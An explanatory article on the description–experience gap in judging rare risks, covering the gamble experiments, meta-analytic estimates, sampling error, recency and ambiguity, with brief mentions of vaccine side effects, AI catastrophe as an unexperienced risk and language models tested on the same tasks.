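# The description–experience gap and the judgment of rare catastrophic risks

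## Two ways of learning about a risk

The description–experience gap is a systematic difference between the choices people make after reading about a risk and the choices they make after living with it. People who learn the probability of a rare event from a description usually act as if the event were more likely than it is, while people who learn about it by watching outcomes one at a time usually act as if it were less likely. Psychologists found the effect in the early 2000s in experiments with small gambles for money. They have since applied it to vaccination, natural disasters and climate change, where a person's own memory can give a different impression of the risk than the statistics do.

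*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) introduces the subject with a disagreement between parents and doctors about the childhood vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Parents who look up the vaccine on an official website read that up to 1 child in 1,000 develops a high fever afterwards and about 1 in 14,000 has a seizure. Doctors can read the same figures, but they also remember the children they have vaccinated, and few have ever seen a seizure follow. At that rate, a doctor would have to vaccinate about 9,700 children to have even odds of seeing one. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) makes the same calculation for the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, assuming 2 seizures per 10,000 injections. A doctor would need to give 3,466 injections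 for even odds of seeing a seizure and 23,024 for a 99% chance.

If people give a rare event more weight when they read about it than when they learn about it from experience, parents who have read about a vaccine's rare side effects can disagree with doctors who have given it many times, even though neither group has its facts wrong. Hertwig and colleagues offered this as an illustration, but their evidence comes from gambles and they did not survey parents or doctors.

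### Description and experience

A decision from description is a choice made after learning the possible outcomes, and usually their probabilities, from words, numbers or pictures, such as those in a weather forecast or the leaflet in a medicine packet. A decision from experience is a choice made after observing outcomes one at a time, with no summary of their probabilities. People make decisions from experience when they cross busy streets or put off backing up their computers.

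Hertwig, Hogarth and Lejarraga (2018) point out in *Experience and description* that experience is concrete and carries immediate authority for the person who had it. People also learn from it with little effort, but they learn poorly from the absence of an event. To allow for an accident that could have happened but did not, they have to imagine it rather than remember it. Descriptions, by contrast, can cover events that are very unlikely or that nobody has lived through, but whoever writes a description decides what to leave out. Colgate once advertised that 80% of dentists recommended its toothpaste, without mentioning that the dentists in the survey could recommend several brands.

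Someone who reads a complete and accurate description of a gamble knows the odds, while someone who samples the gamble can only estimate them. Even a very large sample may not contain every possible outcome, as Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) note in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*.

These researchers all treat description and experience as two ends of a continuum. Reading a warning is itself an experience, and some descriptions preserve more of the original experience than others. A story about one sick child preserves more than a percentage does, and a customer's review preserves more than a star rating. Films also fall between the two ends, because people who watch others suffer can experience it vicariously. Researchers have deliberately tried to get closer to direct experience. *After the virtual flood* tested whether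 a flood simulated in virtual reality would prompt people to spend money on protection, as a real flood might.

Definitions of decisions from experience also vary. *The future of decisions from experience* (Olschewski et al., 2023) defines them as actions based on a person's preferences and shaped by repeated feedback from the consequences of their own choices. This fits a driver or a doctor well, but it fits less well when someone only watches a series of sample outcomes before making one choice, as in many of the experiments.

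### Expected value and decision weight

A gamble strips a risky choice down to its outcomes and their probabilities, and for that reason most of this research uses gambles. One of those in the 2004 study offered these options, in points that the experimenters later exchanged for money:

- Option A: a 10% chance of losing 32, and a 90% chance of losing nothing.
- Option B: a certain loss of 3.

The expected value of an option is the sum of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability: EV = Σ pᵢxᵢ. It is the average result per play over a very large number of plays. Option A's expected value is 0.10 × (−32) + 0.90 × 0 = −3.2 and option B's is −3, so option B is better on average by 0.2 points.

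People's choices often depart from expected value. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes these choices by replacing each probability with a decision weight. The weight is the influence that an outcome has on a choice, and researchers infer it from what people choose.

Suppose a person minds losing 32 points exactly 32 times as much as losing one point. That person will be indifferent between the two options if the large loss has a weight of 3/32, or about 0.094. Someone who chooses option A is acting as if the weight were below 0.094, which underweights the true probability of 0.10. Choosing option B is less informative, because any weight above 0.094 leads to it, including the correct one. A single choice puts only a loose bound on the weight, and that bound depends on the assumption about how much the person minds losing.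 Researchers therefore use many gambles, or compare groups who face the same one. In this gamble, most people who read the odds choose B, while most who sample the outcomes choose A.

Hertwig and Wulff stress that "as if" underweighting is conventionally measured against the true probability, whatever frequency a person happened to observe. If someone tries option A seven times, never meets the loss of 32 and then chooses A, that person has underweighted the loss by this convention, even though nothing in the seven trials hinted that it existed. Much of the later dispute about what causes the gap stems from this convention.

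### Weighting and estimating

People overestimate an event when they think it is more probable than it is. *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events and the contingent recency effect* (Barron and Yechiam, 2009) cites a survey in which teenagers put their chance of dying in the near future at 18.6%, when the actual figure was 0.04%. People overweight an event when they choose as if it were more probable than it is, whatever they believe.

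Barron and Yechiam ran an experiment in which students' choices were inconsistent with their estimates of a risk. Twenty-four students pressed one of two unmarked buttons in each of 100 rounds. One button always took away 3 points. The other took away 20 points with a probability of 15% and otherwise nothing, so both had an expected value of −3. From round 51, the students also estimated, after every choice, the chance that the 20-point loss would come up next. Their estimates averaged 27%. At that probability, the risky button would have taken away an average of 5.4 points a round, so anyone trying to keep their points should have avoided it. Yet they pressed it in 80% of the rounds from 51 on. Fifteen of the 24 overestimated the chance of the loss but chose as if they underweighted it.

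Szollosi, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events*, found the same averages in three further experiments, but they doubt that people were contradicting themselves. Most of their participants seemed to believe that the losses followed a pattern. They thought another loss was unlikely just after one had occurred, and increasingly likely as harmless rounds went by. A person with this belief will press the risky button while a loss seems far off and switch to the safe one when it seems close. Averaged over many rounds, this behaviour gives a high estimate and a high rate of risky choices, even if every choice fits what the person believed at the time. In the two larger experiments, 83% of participants chose the risky button less often when they had just given a higher estimate. At the end they also remembered the losses fairly well, recalling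 about 15 on average after seeing 18.

So the split between belief and choice is real, but smaller than the averages suggest. The same person can remember correctly how often a loss occurred, misjudge whether it will occur next, and still take the gamble. In *The impact of descriptions and incentives on the simultaneous underweighting and overestimation*, the split persisted even among people who had an accurate description of how often the rare event occurred, though it shrank when the experimenters paid for accurate estimates.

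People's choices can also differ from their beliefs for reasons unrelated to weighting. In *The Experience-Experience Gap*, Rosenberg and Eldar (2025) had people observe gains and losses from several imaginary treasure chests, estimate what each chest contained and say which they preferred. People's preferences diverged from their own estimates when they saw all of one chest's outcomes in an unbroken run, but not when the researchers mixed the outcomes of different chests together. Rosenberg and Eldar attribute the divergence to people having a clear picture of the whole range of outcomes, which lets them apply their own sense of value to each one, so that a gain of six coins need not be worth twice a gain of three. Someone who acts against a stated probability may therefore care more or less about the outcome than a simple calculation would imply.

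Barron and Yechiam also looked for the distinction outside the laboratory. In the summer of 2002, after a period of frequent suicide bombings, they questioned 85 students in Israel. About half rated how cautious they had been on different days, and the others rated how likely an attack had seemed. On a five-point scale, caution averaged 3.56 on the day after a deadly attack and 2.58 after a day with no attack. The perceived chance of another attack was lower after a deadly attack, averaging 2.21, than after a day with no attack, when it averaged 3.52. Because different students answered the two sets of questions, and answered from memory, the result cannot establish that the same individuals felt safer and acted more carefully. It does give a reason not to infer people's behaviour from their probability ratings, or the reverse.

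### Three experimental set-ups

Researchers study decisions from experience with what Hertwig and Erev (2009), in *The description–experience gap in risky choice*, call a computerized money machine. The screen shows two unmarked buttons. Each button represents a gamble unknown to the participant, and pressing it draws one outcome at random. The machine comes in three versions.

In the free-sampling version, participants press either button as often as they like, and nothing they see at this stage affects their pay. When they feel ready, they choose one button for a single draw that counts toward their pay. Sampling takes only time and effort, but participants decide when to stop and may do so before the rare outcome has appeared.

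In the partial-feedback version, participants usually play a hundred rounds or more. Every press counts towards their pay, and the screen shows only the outcome of the button they pressed. They therefore have to use the same presses to earn points and to learn about the buttons. Pressing the button that has done better so far earns points but gives no information about the other one. Someone who abandons a button after an early loss may never find out whether the loss was bad luck.

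The full-feedback version also shows the forgone payoff, which is what the other button would have paid in that round. In Barron and Yechiam's experiment, the actual payoff appeared on the chosen button for one second, and the forgone payoff appeared on the other. Participants no longer have to give up points to learn, and they see a button's rare losses even when they avoid it. An investor who follows the price of a share after deciding not to buy it is in a similar position. A driver who chooses one of two roads usually gets only partial feedback, because they don't learn how the other journey would have gone.

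Hertwig and colleagues used free sampling in 2004 to separate the effect of experience from the effect of repeated choice. Earlier studies had compared a single choice from description with hundreds of choices with feedback, so either the experience or the repetition could have produced the difference in choices. With free sampling, both groups make one choice that counts, and only the way of learning differs.

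Even so, playing the machine is very different from facing a disaster. Players survive every loss and can press again. The rare events are also common by the standards of public safety. In most of these experiments, "rare" means a probability of 20% or less, a threshold that Hertwig and colleagues say they chose "somewhat arbitrarily". The rarest outcome in their own gambles had a probability of 2.5%, which is 350 times the probability of a seizure after the vaccine.

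A catastrophe that has never happened is in no one's sample, however long the sample is, so people know of it only through other people's warnings, forecasts and stories. An AI catastrophe, meaning harm from artificial intelligence on the scale of human extinction or of the death or permanent disempowerment of a large part of humanity, would be an example. If the pattern for described events holds, people will give such a catastrophe too much weight. But many of them also use AI every day without great harm, and they will give it too little weight if the pattern for experienced events holds. The descriptions also differ from those in the laboratory because they seldom come with a probability that everyone accepts. It is therefore unclear which of the two patterns, if either, applies.

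## The experiments and the size of the gap

### The founding experiments

Three sets of experiments, published in 2003 and 2004, established the gap.

In their 1979 work on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky offered people a choice between 3 for certain and an 80% chance of 4, with nothing otherwise. The gamble is worth 3.2 on average, but only 20% took it. Barron and Erev (2003), in *Small feedback-based decisions and their limited correspondence to description-based decisions*, put the same two options behind unmarked buttons. Their participants played the partial-feedback version, in which every press counts, and chose the gamble 63% of the time across all rounds. The gamble was thus more popular with people who experienced the 20% chance of getting nothing than with people who read about it.

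*Note on "Small Feedback-based Decisions and Their Limited Correspondence to Description-based Decisions"* (Blavatskyy, 2003) reports results for other pairs of options, averaged over 400 rounds and 48 participants. When the choice was between a certain gain of 3 and a 10% chance of gaining 32, 72% took the certain 3. When the same amounts were losses, 60% took the 10% chance of losing 32 over a certain loss of 3. Participants showed almost no preference between a 25% chance of 3 and a 20% chance of 4, splitting 49% to 51%.

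Because Kahneman and Tversky's participants made only one choice, repetition could also have caused the difference. Two further studies therefore used free sampling.

Weber, Shafir and Blais (2004), in *Predicting Risk Sensitivity in Humans and Lower Animals*, came to the question from research on foraging. Bees and birds cannot read odds, so they learn what a flower or feeder offers by visiting it. Weber and colleagues collected 226 comparable choices from earlier studies of people and found that all of them involved described options. They then had 110 students at Ohio State University learn by sampling, roughly as the animals do. Each student was given two decks of 50 cards with the same average payoff. Every card in one deck paid the same amount, while cards in the other paid either nothing or a larger amount. The students turned over cards and put them back until they had a preference,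 which took about 20 cards, and then drew one card from the deck they preferred. They did this for five pairs of decks, and a die roll determined which of the five draws they were paid for. Another 55 students saw the same options as pie charts labeled with the probabilities.

When the choice was between $1 for certain and a 10% chance of $10, 68% of the students who sampled cards took the certain dollar, compared with 40% of those who saw the charts. When the choice was between $9 for certain and a 90% chance of $10, 24% of the samplers took the certain $9, compared with 72% of those who saw the charts. In both cases the samplers chose as if the unlikely outcome hardly mattered, whether it was winning $10 or getting nothing.

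The rarity of an outcome cannot explain all of these results. When the choice was between $1 for certain and an even chance of $2, 58% of the samplers took the dollar, compared with 24% of the students who saw the charts, although neither outcome of that gamble is rare. Weber and colleagues proposed an explanation that did not mention rare events, in which people who learn by sampling judge how much an option varies relative to how much it pays. The coefficient of variation measures this by dividing the standard deviation by the expected value. Both the 10% and the 90% chance of $10 have a standard deviation of $3, but their expected values are $1 and $9, so their coefficients are 300% and 33%. The samplers were more cautious when the coefficient was higher, but this evidence is suggestive at best because there were only five pairs of decks and the two groups were recruited for separate experiments.

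Hertwig and colleagues made the cleanest comparison. They divided 100 students at the Technion in Haifa into two groups of 50. One group read the gambles on a screen, and the other sampled them by pressing buttons. Each student faced only three of the six problems, so every percentage in the table comes from 25 people.

| Option with the higher expected value | Alternative | Chose it from description | Chose it from experience | Difference in points |
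|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4 | 3 for certain | 36% | 88% | 52 |
| 20% chance of 4 | 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 44% | 20 |
| Certain loss of 3 | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% | 36 |
| Certain loss of 3 | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% | 28 |
| 10% chance of 32 | 3 for certain | 48% | 20% | 28 |
| 2.5% chance of 32 | 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 12% | 52 |

The average difference was 36 percentage points. All six differences were in the direction Hertwig and colleagues had predicted, and only the 20-point difference was small enough to be plausibly due to chance. The percentages for the students who sampled were also similar to those Barron and Erev had found with the same problems (a correlation of 0.93), so the effect did not depend on repetition.

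### From choices to decision weights

The third problem in the table most resembles a decision about insurance. The certain loss of 3 is like a premium, and the 10% chance of losing 32 is like the damage an uninsured person risks. Of the students who read the odds, 64% chose the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who sampled the outcomes.

Turning these choices into decision weights requires an assumption about how bad the losses feel. Prospect theory usually represents the badness of losing x as x raised to a power α. If w is the weight of the large loss, a person will pay the premium when

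w × 32^α > 3^α, or equivalently w > (3/32)^α.

If α is 1, this is the familiar threshold of 0.094, and someone who weights the loss accurately will prefer to pay. But the pain of a loss usually grows more slowly than its size, which makes α less than 1. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated it at 0.88, which raises the threshold to about 0.12. Someone who weights the loss accurately would then run the risk, and anyone who pays the premium is acting as if the chance of the loss were more than 12%. Researchers therefore read the choices of the 64% as overweighting.

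The 72% of samplers who ran the risk underweighted the loss if α is 1. If α is 0.88, their weight could have been anything up to 0.12, which includes the correct weight of 0.10. Whether they underweighted the loss therefore depends on an assumption about how people feel about losses. It is safer to conclude from the difference of 36 percentage points between the groups that the loss had less influence on the samplers than on the readers. This assumes that reading and sampling leave people feeling much the same about losing 32 points.

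The results also fit a rule that uses no weights. Blavatskyy showed that most of Barron and Erev's participants chose as if picking the option more likely to pay better in any one round. Going without insurance turns out better nine times out of ten, so the rule favours it. The rule also favours an 80% chance of 4 over a certain 3, and a certain 3 over a 10% chance of 32, as most of the participants did. It favours neither a 25% chance of 3 nor a 20% chance of 4, and the participants split almost evenly between those two.

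This rule ignores the size of the loss, which is worrying for rare disasters. Someone who follows it would make the same choice if the uninsured damage were 3,200 instead of 32. The experiments cannot establish whether people follow it when losses are that large, but they show that a choice can look like the result of a misjudged probability even when the person never considered the probability of the rare event as such.

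### The average over many experiments

Differences of 36 points between groups of 25 people may be partly due to chance. For their 2018 meta-analysis, Wulff and colleagues obtained the original records of most of the experiments in which people had sampled gambles before choosing. The records covered 4,400 people who made 45,239 choices from experience, and 2,208 people who made 31,353 choices from description. Wulff and colleagues estimated the gap from the free-sampling data sets that included both kinds of choice.

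They measured the gap in two ways. The rare-event measure uses the option with the rarest outcome. If that outcome is bad, such as losing 32, the gap is how many percentage points more often people choose the option from experience than from description. If the outcome is good, such as winning 32, the gap is how many points less often they choose it from experience. In the insurance problem, 72% of samplers and 36% of readers took the option with the large loss, a gap of 36 points. Over all the data sets, the gap averaged 9.7 points and was in the expected direction in 21 of 33.

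The prospect-theory measure predicts what someone who overweights rare events would choose, using a formula for decision weights from Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 version of the theory. The formula gives a 10% chance of a loss a weight of about 0.17, well above the 0.12 needed for someone to pay the premium, so it predicts that people will pay. The gap is the percentage of choices from description that match the predictions minus the percentage of choices from experience that do. It averaged 13.4 percentage points and was in the expected direction in 29 of 35 data sets.

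The two measures made the same prediction in 67% of the cases. They can differ when both options contain an unlikely outcome. In a choice between a 20% chance of 4 and a 25% chance of 3, the rare-event measure uses only the 4, even though the 3 is almost as unlikely. The prospect-theory measure uses both, and Wulff and colleagues suggest it may be the better measure for such pairs.

Both averages depend heavily on which problems the researchers used. The gap was about 20 points when people chose between a risky option and a certain one. When both options were risky, it nearly vanished on the rare-event measure and shrank substantially on the prospect-theory measure. Only 28% of the pooled choices involved a certain option, and two studies supplied more than half of the rest. If those two studies had been smaller, the overall average would probably have been higher. The figure for the kind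 of choice someone faces is therefore more informative than the average.

Insurance replaces an uncertain loss with a known price, so the relevant figure is 20 points. Vaccination is different because a parent who refuses a vaccine to avoid a seizure leaves the child exposed to the disease. Both options are risky, so the meta-analysis gives less reason to expect a large gap. But one of the two largest differences in the 2004 study came from a choice between two risky options, a 2.5% chance of 32 and a 25% chance of 3.

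The gap also grew as the rarest outcome became less likely, though only when the alternative was certain. Most of the rare outcomes in these gambles had probabilities of at least a few percent, so the trend may not continue down to one in a million, and the gap may not be larger still for the kinds of disaster that worry governments.

Other features of the experiments mattered less, or less consistently. The gap was larger for gambles that involved losses on the prospect-theory measure, but not on the rare-event measure. In the few studies that recorded the order of the problems, the gap narrowed as people worked through them. Paying people according to their choices made no detectable difference. Wulff and colleagues found signs that some studies with unwelcome results had gone unpublished, but correcting for this did not change their conclusions. Their estimates apply to free sampling.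 Their preliminary comparison for repeated choices with feedback suggested a gap of similar size when one option was certain.

### Recent tests

Researchers who study repeated choice still consider the effect of experience well established. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) calls the underweighting of rare events one of the most robust findings on decisions from experience. Recent experiments with free sampling, however, have produced more varied results.

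In *Is There a Description–Experience Gap in Choices*, Tiede, Gaissmaier and Pachur (2025) first ran an online experiment in which 246 people chose between gambles for gains. Among those who read the odds, 48% of choices fitted the overweighting of rare events, compared with 43% among those who sampled, a gap in the usual direction but of only five points. The second experiment, run in a laboratory with students in Konstanz, used 112 problems. Across all 229 participants, the gap reversed, with 49% of choices from description and 55% of choices from experience fitting overweighting.

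The choice of gambles may explain much of this. Six of the 112 problems came from the 2004 study, but 81 were randomly generated, and a random pair of gambles will rarely set a certain amount against a small chance of something much larger. In the online experiment, three of the four problems taken from the 2004 study still produced a difference in the original direction. The gap thus seems to appear reliably in some kinds of choice, but not in every case where one person reads a description of the gambles and another samples them.

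Tiede and colleagues were mainly interested in choices between one described option and one experienced option. Patients face this choice when they compare a medicine they have taken for years with a new one they have read about in a leaflet. Participants treated values and probabilities differently when both options were described than when both were experienced. This difference disappeared when one option was described and the other experienced, and participants showed no general preference for the described or the experienced option. Ert and Trautmann (2014) had found the usual pattern in such mixed choices, but Tiede and colleagues point out that the 2014 analysis did not account for the outcomes people had actually drawn, so unrepresentative samples could have produced the result.

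The form of the description also affects the gap. *Comparing the Description-Experience Gap Across Numerical and Pictographic Risk Representations* reports two experiments in which the same people chose between gambles shown as numbers and as arrays of icons, with and without sampling. The gap was smaller with icons, mainly because people responded differently to the descriptions. It remained smaller when participants could see a record of their past draws, which suggests that the icons did more than spare people the effort of remembering. The size of the gap may therefore depend on whether a warning gives a percentage or shows the same risk as coloured figures.

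### What the gambles leave out

The stakes in these experiments were tiny. In the 2004 study, each point was worth 2 cents, so the large loss of 32 points came to 64 cents, and the students also received $4.50 for turning up. In the insurance problem, the worse option cost an average of 0.2 points (less than half a cent) more than the better one. People might reasonably give such a choice little thought.

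Higher pay seems to make people more careful. In an experiment by Hau and colleagues (2008), which Wulff and colleagues include, participants drew about 33 samples per problem instead of 11 when the pay was multiplied by ten. A gap of 13 points remained, so boredom alone probably does not explain the effect. But the pay was still small, at ten times a few cents, and no experiment can expose people to a loss that would ruin them.

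Choices about money may also be a poor guide to choices about lives. Weber and colleagues reviewed earlier studies of described gambles and found that people's choices depended heavily on what was at stake. People took more risks to avoid losing human lives than to avoid other losses, and they were less cautious about gains when the gains were lives saved. Real payments made people more cautious than hypothetical ones did. All of those studies used descriptions, so they do not show how sampling would change choices about lives, but they give reason to doubt that results from small sums apply directly to such choices.

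Another difference is that a player can recover from a loss. Over 400 rounds of the insurance problem, someone who always took the risk would suffer the large loss about 40 times but lose only 1,280 points on average, compared with 1,200 for someone who always paid the premium. Expected value is a sensible standard for such a player. It is less obviously sensible for a society facing a disaster that nobody would survive, because later good luck could not make up for the loss.

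A player who meets the loss 40 times also has plenty of chances to learn about it. If the loss had a probability of 1 in 10,000, a player who pressed the button 400 times would have a 96% chance of never seeing it. Few experiments come close to this situation, although it is normal for people living with a catastrophic hazard. Laboratory averages mostly combine people who have seen the rare event with people who have not, but almost no one has seen a sufficiently rare disaster.

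*Information asymmetry in decision from description versus decision from experience* objects that most of the evidence for the gap comes from comparing one kind of description task with minor variations of a single sampling task from 2004. In these tasks, the groups differ in what they know as well as in how they learned it.

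## Why experienced rare events carry too little weight

A short run of draws may contain the rare outcome too seldom or not at all, so some of the gap must come from what people have seen rather than how they weigh it. Researchers have argued since 2006 about how much other causes contribute. The answer matters for unprecedented catastrophes because several of the proposed causes can operate only after the rare event has happened at least once.

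### Small samples

Suppose 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble in which a loss has a probability of 10%. On average they should see two losses. The binomial distribution gives the chance of seeing exactly k:

P(k) = [20! / (k!(20 − k)!)] × 0.1^k × 0.9^(20 − k)

About 392 of the 1,000 people will see the loss less often than expected (once or never), 285 will see it exactly twice, and 323 will see it more often. The average is still two because a few people see five or six losses, while nobody can fall more than two below the average.

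The rarer an event is, the more likely a small sample is to miss it, and the more a sample that includes it overstates its frequency. If a loss has a 1% probability, about 82% of people never see it in 20 draws. The other 18% see it at least once, which is at least five times as often as its probability warrants.

The chance of missing an event in all of n draws is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to one half gives the number of draws a person needs for an even chance of seeing the event:

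n = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − p)

If a side effect follows 2 injections in 10,000, a doctor has to give 3,466 injections to have an even chance of seeing it at least once. For a small probability p, the number of observations needed is roughly 0.7 divided by p, so an event with a probability of one in a million takes about 700,000 observations.

Participants in free-sampling experiments stop long before they have a reliable sample. Wulff and colleagues found a median of 20 draws across both options, and only 14 when one of the options was certain. If half of those 14 draws go to the risky option, a participant has a 48% chance of never seeing a loss that occurs 10% of the time. Participants missed at least one possible outcome in 36% of the 40,246 trials in which they could stop when they liked.

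People may stop early because a small sample makes the choice look easy. Someone who draws seven times from the insurance gamble without meeting the loss of 32 sees one button that loses nothing and another that loses 3. In the pooled experiments, the averages of the two options typically differed by about 40% in people's samples, compared with 19% in the described gambles. Mood also seems to affect when people stop. In two experiments that Wulff and colleagues list, fearful participants drew about 45 times, while happy ones drew 28 times in one and 6 in the other.

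After they stop sampling, most people choose the option with the higher average in their sample. They did so in 66% of cases when the sample contained every possible outcome, and in 89% when it did not. Someone can calculate this average by adding up the outcomes and dividing by the number of draws, without thinking about probabilities. This method gives full weight to every outcome in the sample but still ignores a loss that never appeared in it.

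### Remembered cases and recent events

Rare events continue to have too little influence in long experiments with full feedback, even though sampling error shrinks as experience grows. In one task in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, people chose 100 times between getting nothing and a gamble with a 90% chance of gaining 1 point and a 10% chance of losing 10. They took the gamble in 71% of the rounds, although it loses 0.1 points on average and a typical participant would see the large loss about ten times.

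One explanation is that people base each choice on a few remembered cases, however many they have seen. Mason, Ludvig and colleagues (2023), in *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, simulated people who recall three past outcomes at random and choose the option with the better average. If a loss occurs 10% of the time, the chance that all three recalled cases are harmless is 0.9³, or about 73%. Such a person will usually choose as if the loss did not exist, even after experiencing it many times. *Beware of black swans* (de Palma, Abdellaoui and colleagues, 2014), a joint review by researchers from several sides of the debate, reports that models implying reliance on a small set of past experiences won two competitions to forecast choices made with feedback.

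The way people search can add to the effect. The same review describes a study in which people who kept switching between two buttons tended to choose the one that had won more of the head-to-head comparisons. Choosing this way, like the rule Blavatskyy proposed, ignores how large each win or loss was. People who sampled one button several times before trying the other were more sensitive to rare, large outcomes.

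Recency can have a similar effect. Suppose a person keeps a running value V for the risky button and, after each outcome x, moves V a fifth of the way towards it:

V(new) = V(old) + 0.2 × (x − V(old))

The latest outcome then has a weight of 20%, while an outcome from ten rounds before it has a weight of about 2%. In the insurance problem, V is close to 0 after a long harmless run, so the person presses the risky button. A loss of 32 drops V to −6.4, and the person switches to the certain loss of 3. With full feedback, four harmless rounds bring V back up to −2.6, and the person returns to the risky button. Losses come ten rounds apart on average, so this person presses the risky button in more than half of the rounds, although it is the worse option. The rule makes the person too cautious just after a loss and not cautious enough the rest of the time.

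With partial feedback, the caution may never end. Someone who leaves the risky button when V is −6.4 sees no more of its outcomes, so V stays at −6.4 even if the button would have been harmless for the next hundred rounds. The organisational theorists Jerker Denrell and James March named this the hot-stove effect in 2001, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones as well. People correct an estimate raised by good luck more easily than one lowered by bad luck, because they keep testing the options they like. The few people who have suffered a rare disaster can therefore give it too much weight, while everyone else can give it too little.

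It is less clear how much recency contributes when people sample freely before making one choice. Of 21 earlier results, ten showed recency, nine showed no effect of order and two showed a stronger influence of early outcomes. Wulff and colleagues found recency only when people decided for themselves when to stop, and not when the experimenter fixed the number of draws. When people chose when to stop, later draws predicted the final choice four to eight percentage points better than earlier ones. Fading memory would produce the opposite pattern, because the fixed samples tended to be longer and so harder to remember. People may instead stop when they see an outcome that settles their choice, which makes their last draws agree with it. Wulff and colleagues point out that this way of stopping cannot by itself cause underweighting.

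Plonsky, Teodorescu and Erev found in 2015 that the influence of a rare event drops, rises again and then declines, and *LLM Agents Display Human Biases* reports the same pattern in new participants. After losing 10 points on the gamble, 33% of people switched away from it in the next round, compared with 22% after a gain. Three rounds after the loss, however, people took the gamble more often than at any other point. They then grew more cautious over the following rounds. In earlier studies, this caution usually peaked 12 to 15 rounds after the event.

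This delayed rebound fits the belief that Szollosi and colleagues described, in which a loss is unlikely just after another loss and then becomes increasingly due. Plonsky and colleagues attribute it to a search for patterns, in which people look back to moments that followed a similar run of outcomes and see what came next. Few earlier moments match, so even someone with a long record relies on a small sample. This habit would be sensible where dangers come in patterns, but it misleads people when outcomes are independent.

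Two language models from 2024 also underweighted rare events in these tasks, but they did so by following the latest outcome and showed no delayed rebound. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) found that 20 models chose differently when given a list of past outcomes instead of stated odds, especially the models not trained in mathematical reasoning. Neither the rebound nor fading memory therefore seems necessary for a gap, at least in language models.

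### Whether the gap is only sampling error

Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued for the sampling-error explanation in 2006 by reanalysing the choices that Hertwig and colleagues had collected. They replaced the true probability of each outcome with the frequency each student had observed, or with the student's own estimate. *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap* (Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer, 2022) reports that the usual weights of prospect theory, which overweight rare events, then explained the choices well enough. The students' estimates also had a correlation of 0.97 with the frequencies they had seen. On this account, people who sample outcomes weight rare events as people who read descriptions do, but the probabilities they see are different.

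Averaging over many people can strengthen the illusion, as Aydogan and Gao (2020) point out in *Experience and rationality under risk*. In their example, everyone draws five times from a gamble with a 10% outcome. Half never see the outcome, and half see it once. If the gamble is the insurance problem, those who never saw the loss have no reason to pay the premium, while those who saw it in 20% of their draws will pay. Everyone who reads "10%" and overweights it will also pay. A researcher who compared the samplers with the readers would find a gap of 50 percentage points, even though every sampler who had seen the loss overweighted it.

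Several teams have given both groups the same information. Some made participants draw 100 times or arranged the draws to match the stated probabilities. Others showed each reader the frequencies that one sampler had observed, a method called yoking. Wulff and colleagues calculated that an average gap of 14.8 percentage points remained in these studies, with individual results between 3.5 and 26.1 points. This average should probably be compared with the gap of about 20 points for choices that include an option with a certain outcome, because most of these studies used such choices. By that comparison, equalising the samples removes less than half of the gap.

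Each method has a drawback. Yoking left gaps of only 4.8 and 10 points, but it can hide a difference. If a sampler never drew the gain of 32, the matching reader chooses between a certain 0 and a certain 3, and both people will take the 3. Fixing the number of draws takes away the sampler's decision about when to stop. Wulff and colleagues avoided both problems by searching their records for trials in which a person's sample happened to fall within a tenth of the true probabilities. Of about 41,000 trials, 3,681 qualified, and the gap remained. In five of the six problems with enough of these trials, the rare event had less influence on samplers than on readers. The qualifying trials are not a random selection, but the result agrees with the experiments that controlled the samples.

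Sampling error therefore does not explain the whole gap. But a gap that remains when samples are equal does not prove that people underweight what they have experienced, because both groups may overweight the rare event. For example, people who read the odds might treat a 10% chance as 17%, while people who sample treat it as 13%. Researchers who have estimated decision weights from the frequencies people saw disagree about whether underweighting or overweighting is typical. Of the analyses that Wulff and colleagues reviewed, 12 found underweighting and 14 found overweighting. Three more found overweighting that was weaker than in description, one found nearly accurate weights and two were inconclusive. Two teams that fitted models to the same choices reached opposite conclusions.

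Andreas Glöckner and colleagues found a reversed gap in 2016. In three new experiments and a reanalysis of older data, people who sampled the options overweighted rare events more than people who read the odds. Many of the choices were between two risky options, where the usual gap is small. The result suggests that part of the usual gap comes from the certain option. Readers know that this option is certain, but someone who has only drawn a 3 from it five times in a row does not. Klingebiel and Zhu (2022), in *Sample decisions with description and experience*, note that someone who has seen one button pay two different amounts may expect the other to vary too. Samplers may therefore give too much weight to an imagined rare outcome of the certain option, which would look like neglect of the real rare event in the risky one.

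### Uncertainty about the odds

Someone who has seen two losses in 20 draws knows less than someone who is told that the chance of a loss is 10%, because the sampler cannot rule out a probability of 5% or 20%. Economists call this uncertainty ambiguity, and many people dislike it. In experiments that go back to Daniel Ellsberg's work in 1961, they prefer to bet on an urn whose contents they know. Abdellaoui and colleagues found in 2011 that people were less optimistic about gambles they had sampled than about the same gambles when described, even when sampling error played no part. But ambiguity aversion alone cannot explain why people accept an experienced chance of a large loss. It should have made samplers avoid the risky button in the insurance problem, and most of them chose it.

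Klingebiel and Zhu measure the uncertainty without assuming anything about how people feel. In their example, a manager can keep an old product that earns $2 million or launch a new one. Of five similar launches, one earned $12 million and the other four earned nothing. The launch earns more on average if its chance of success is above 2/12, or 16.7%. If the manager starts out regarding every success rate as equally likely, the five results give a beta distribution for the success rate with parameters 2 and 5, 26% of which lies below 16.7%. The manager can therefore be 26% confident that the old product is better, a figure Klingebiel and Zhu call statistical confidence. It is zero for someone who knows that the chance of success is exactly 20%. By the usual convention, a manager who keeps the old product is underweighting a rare success, but the choice is easier to defend after five observations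 than after an exact statement of the odds.

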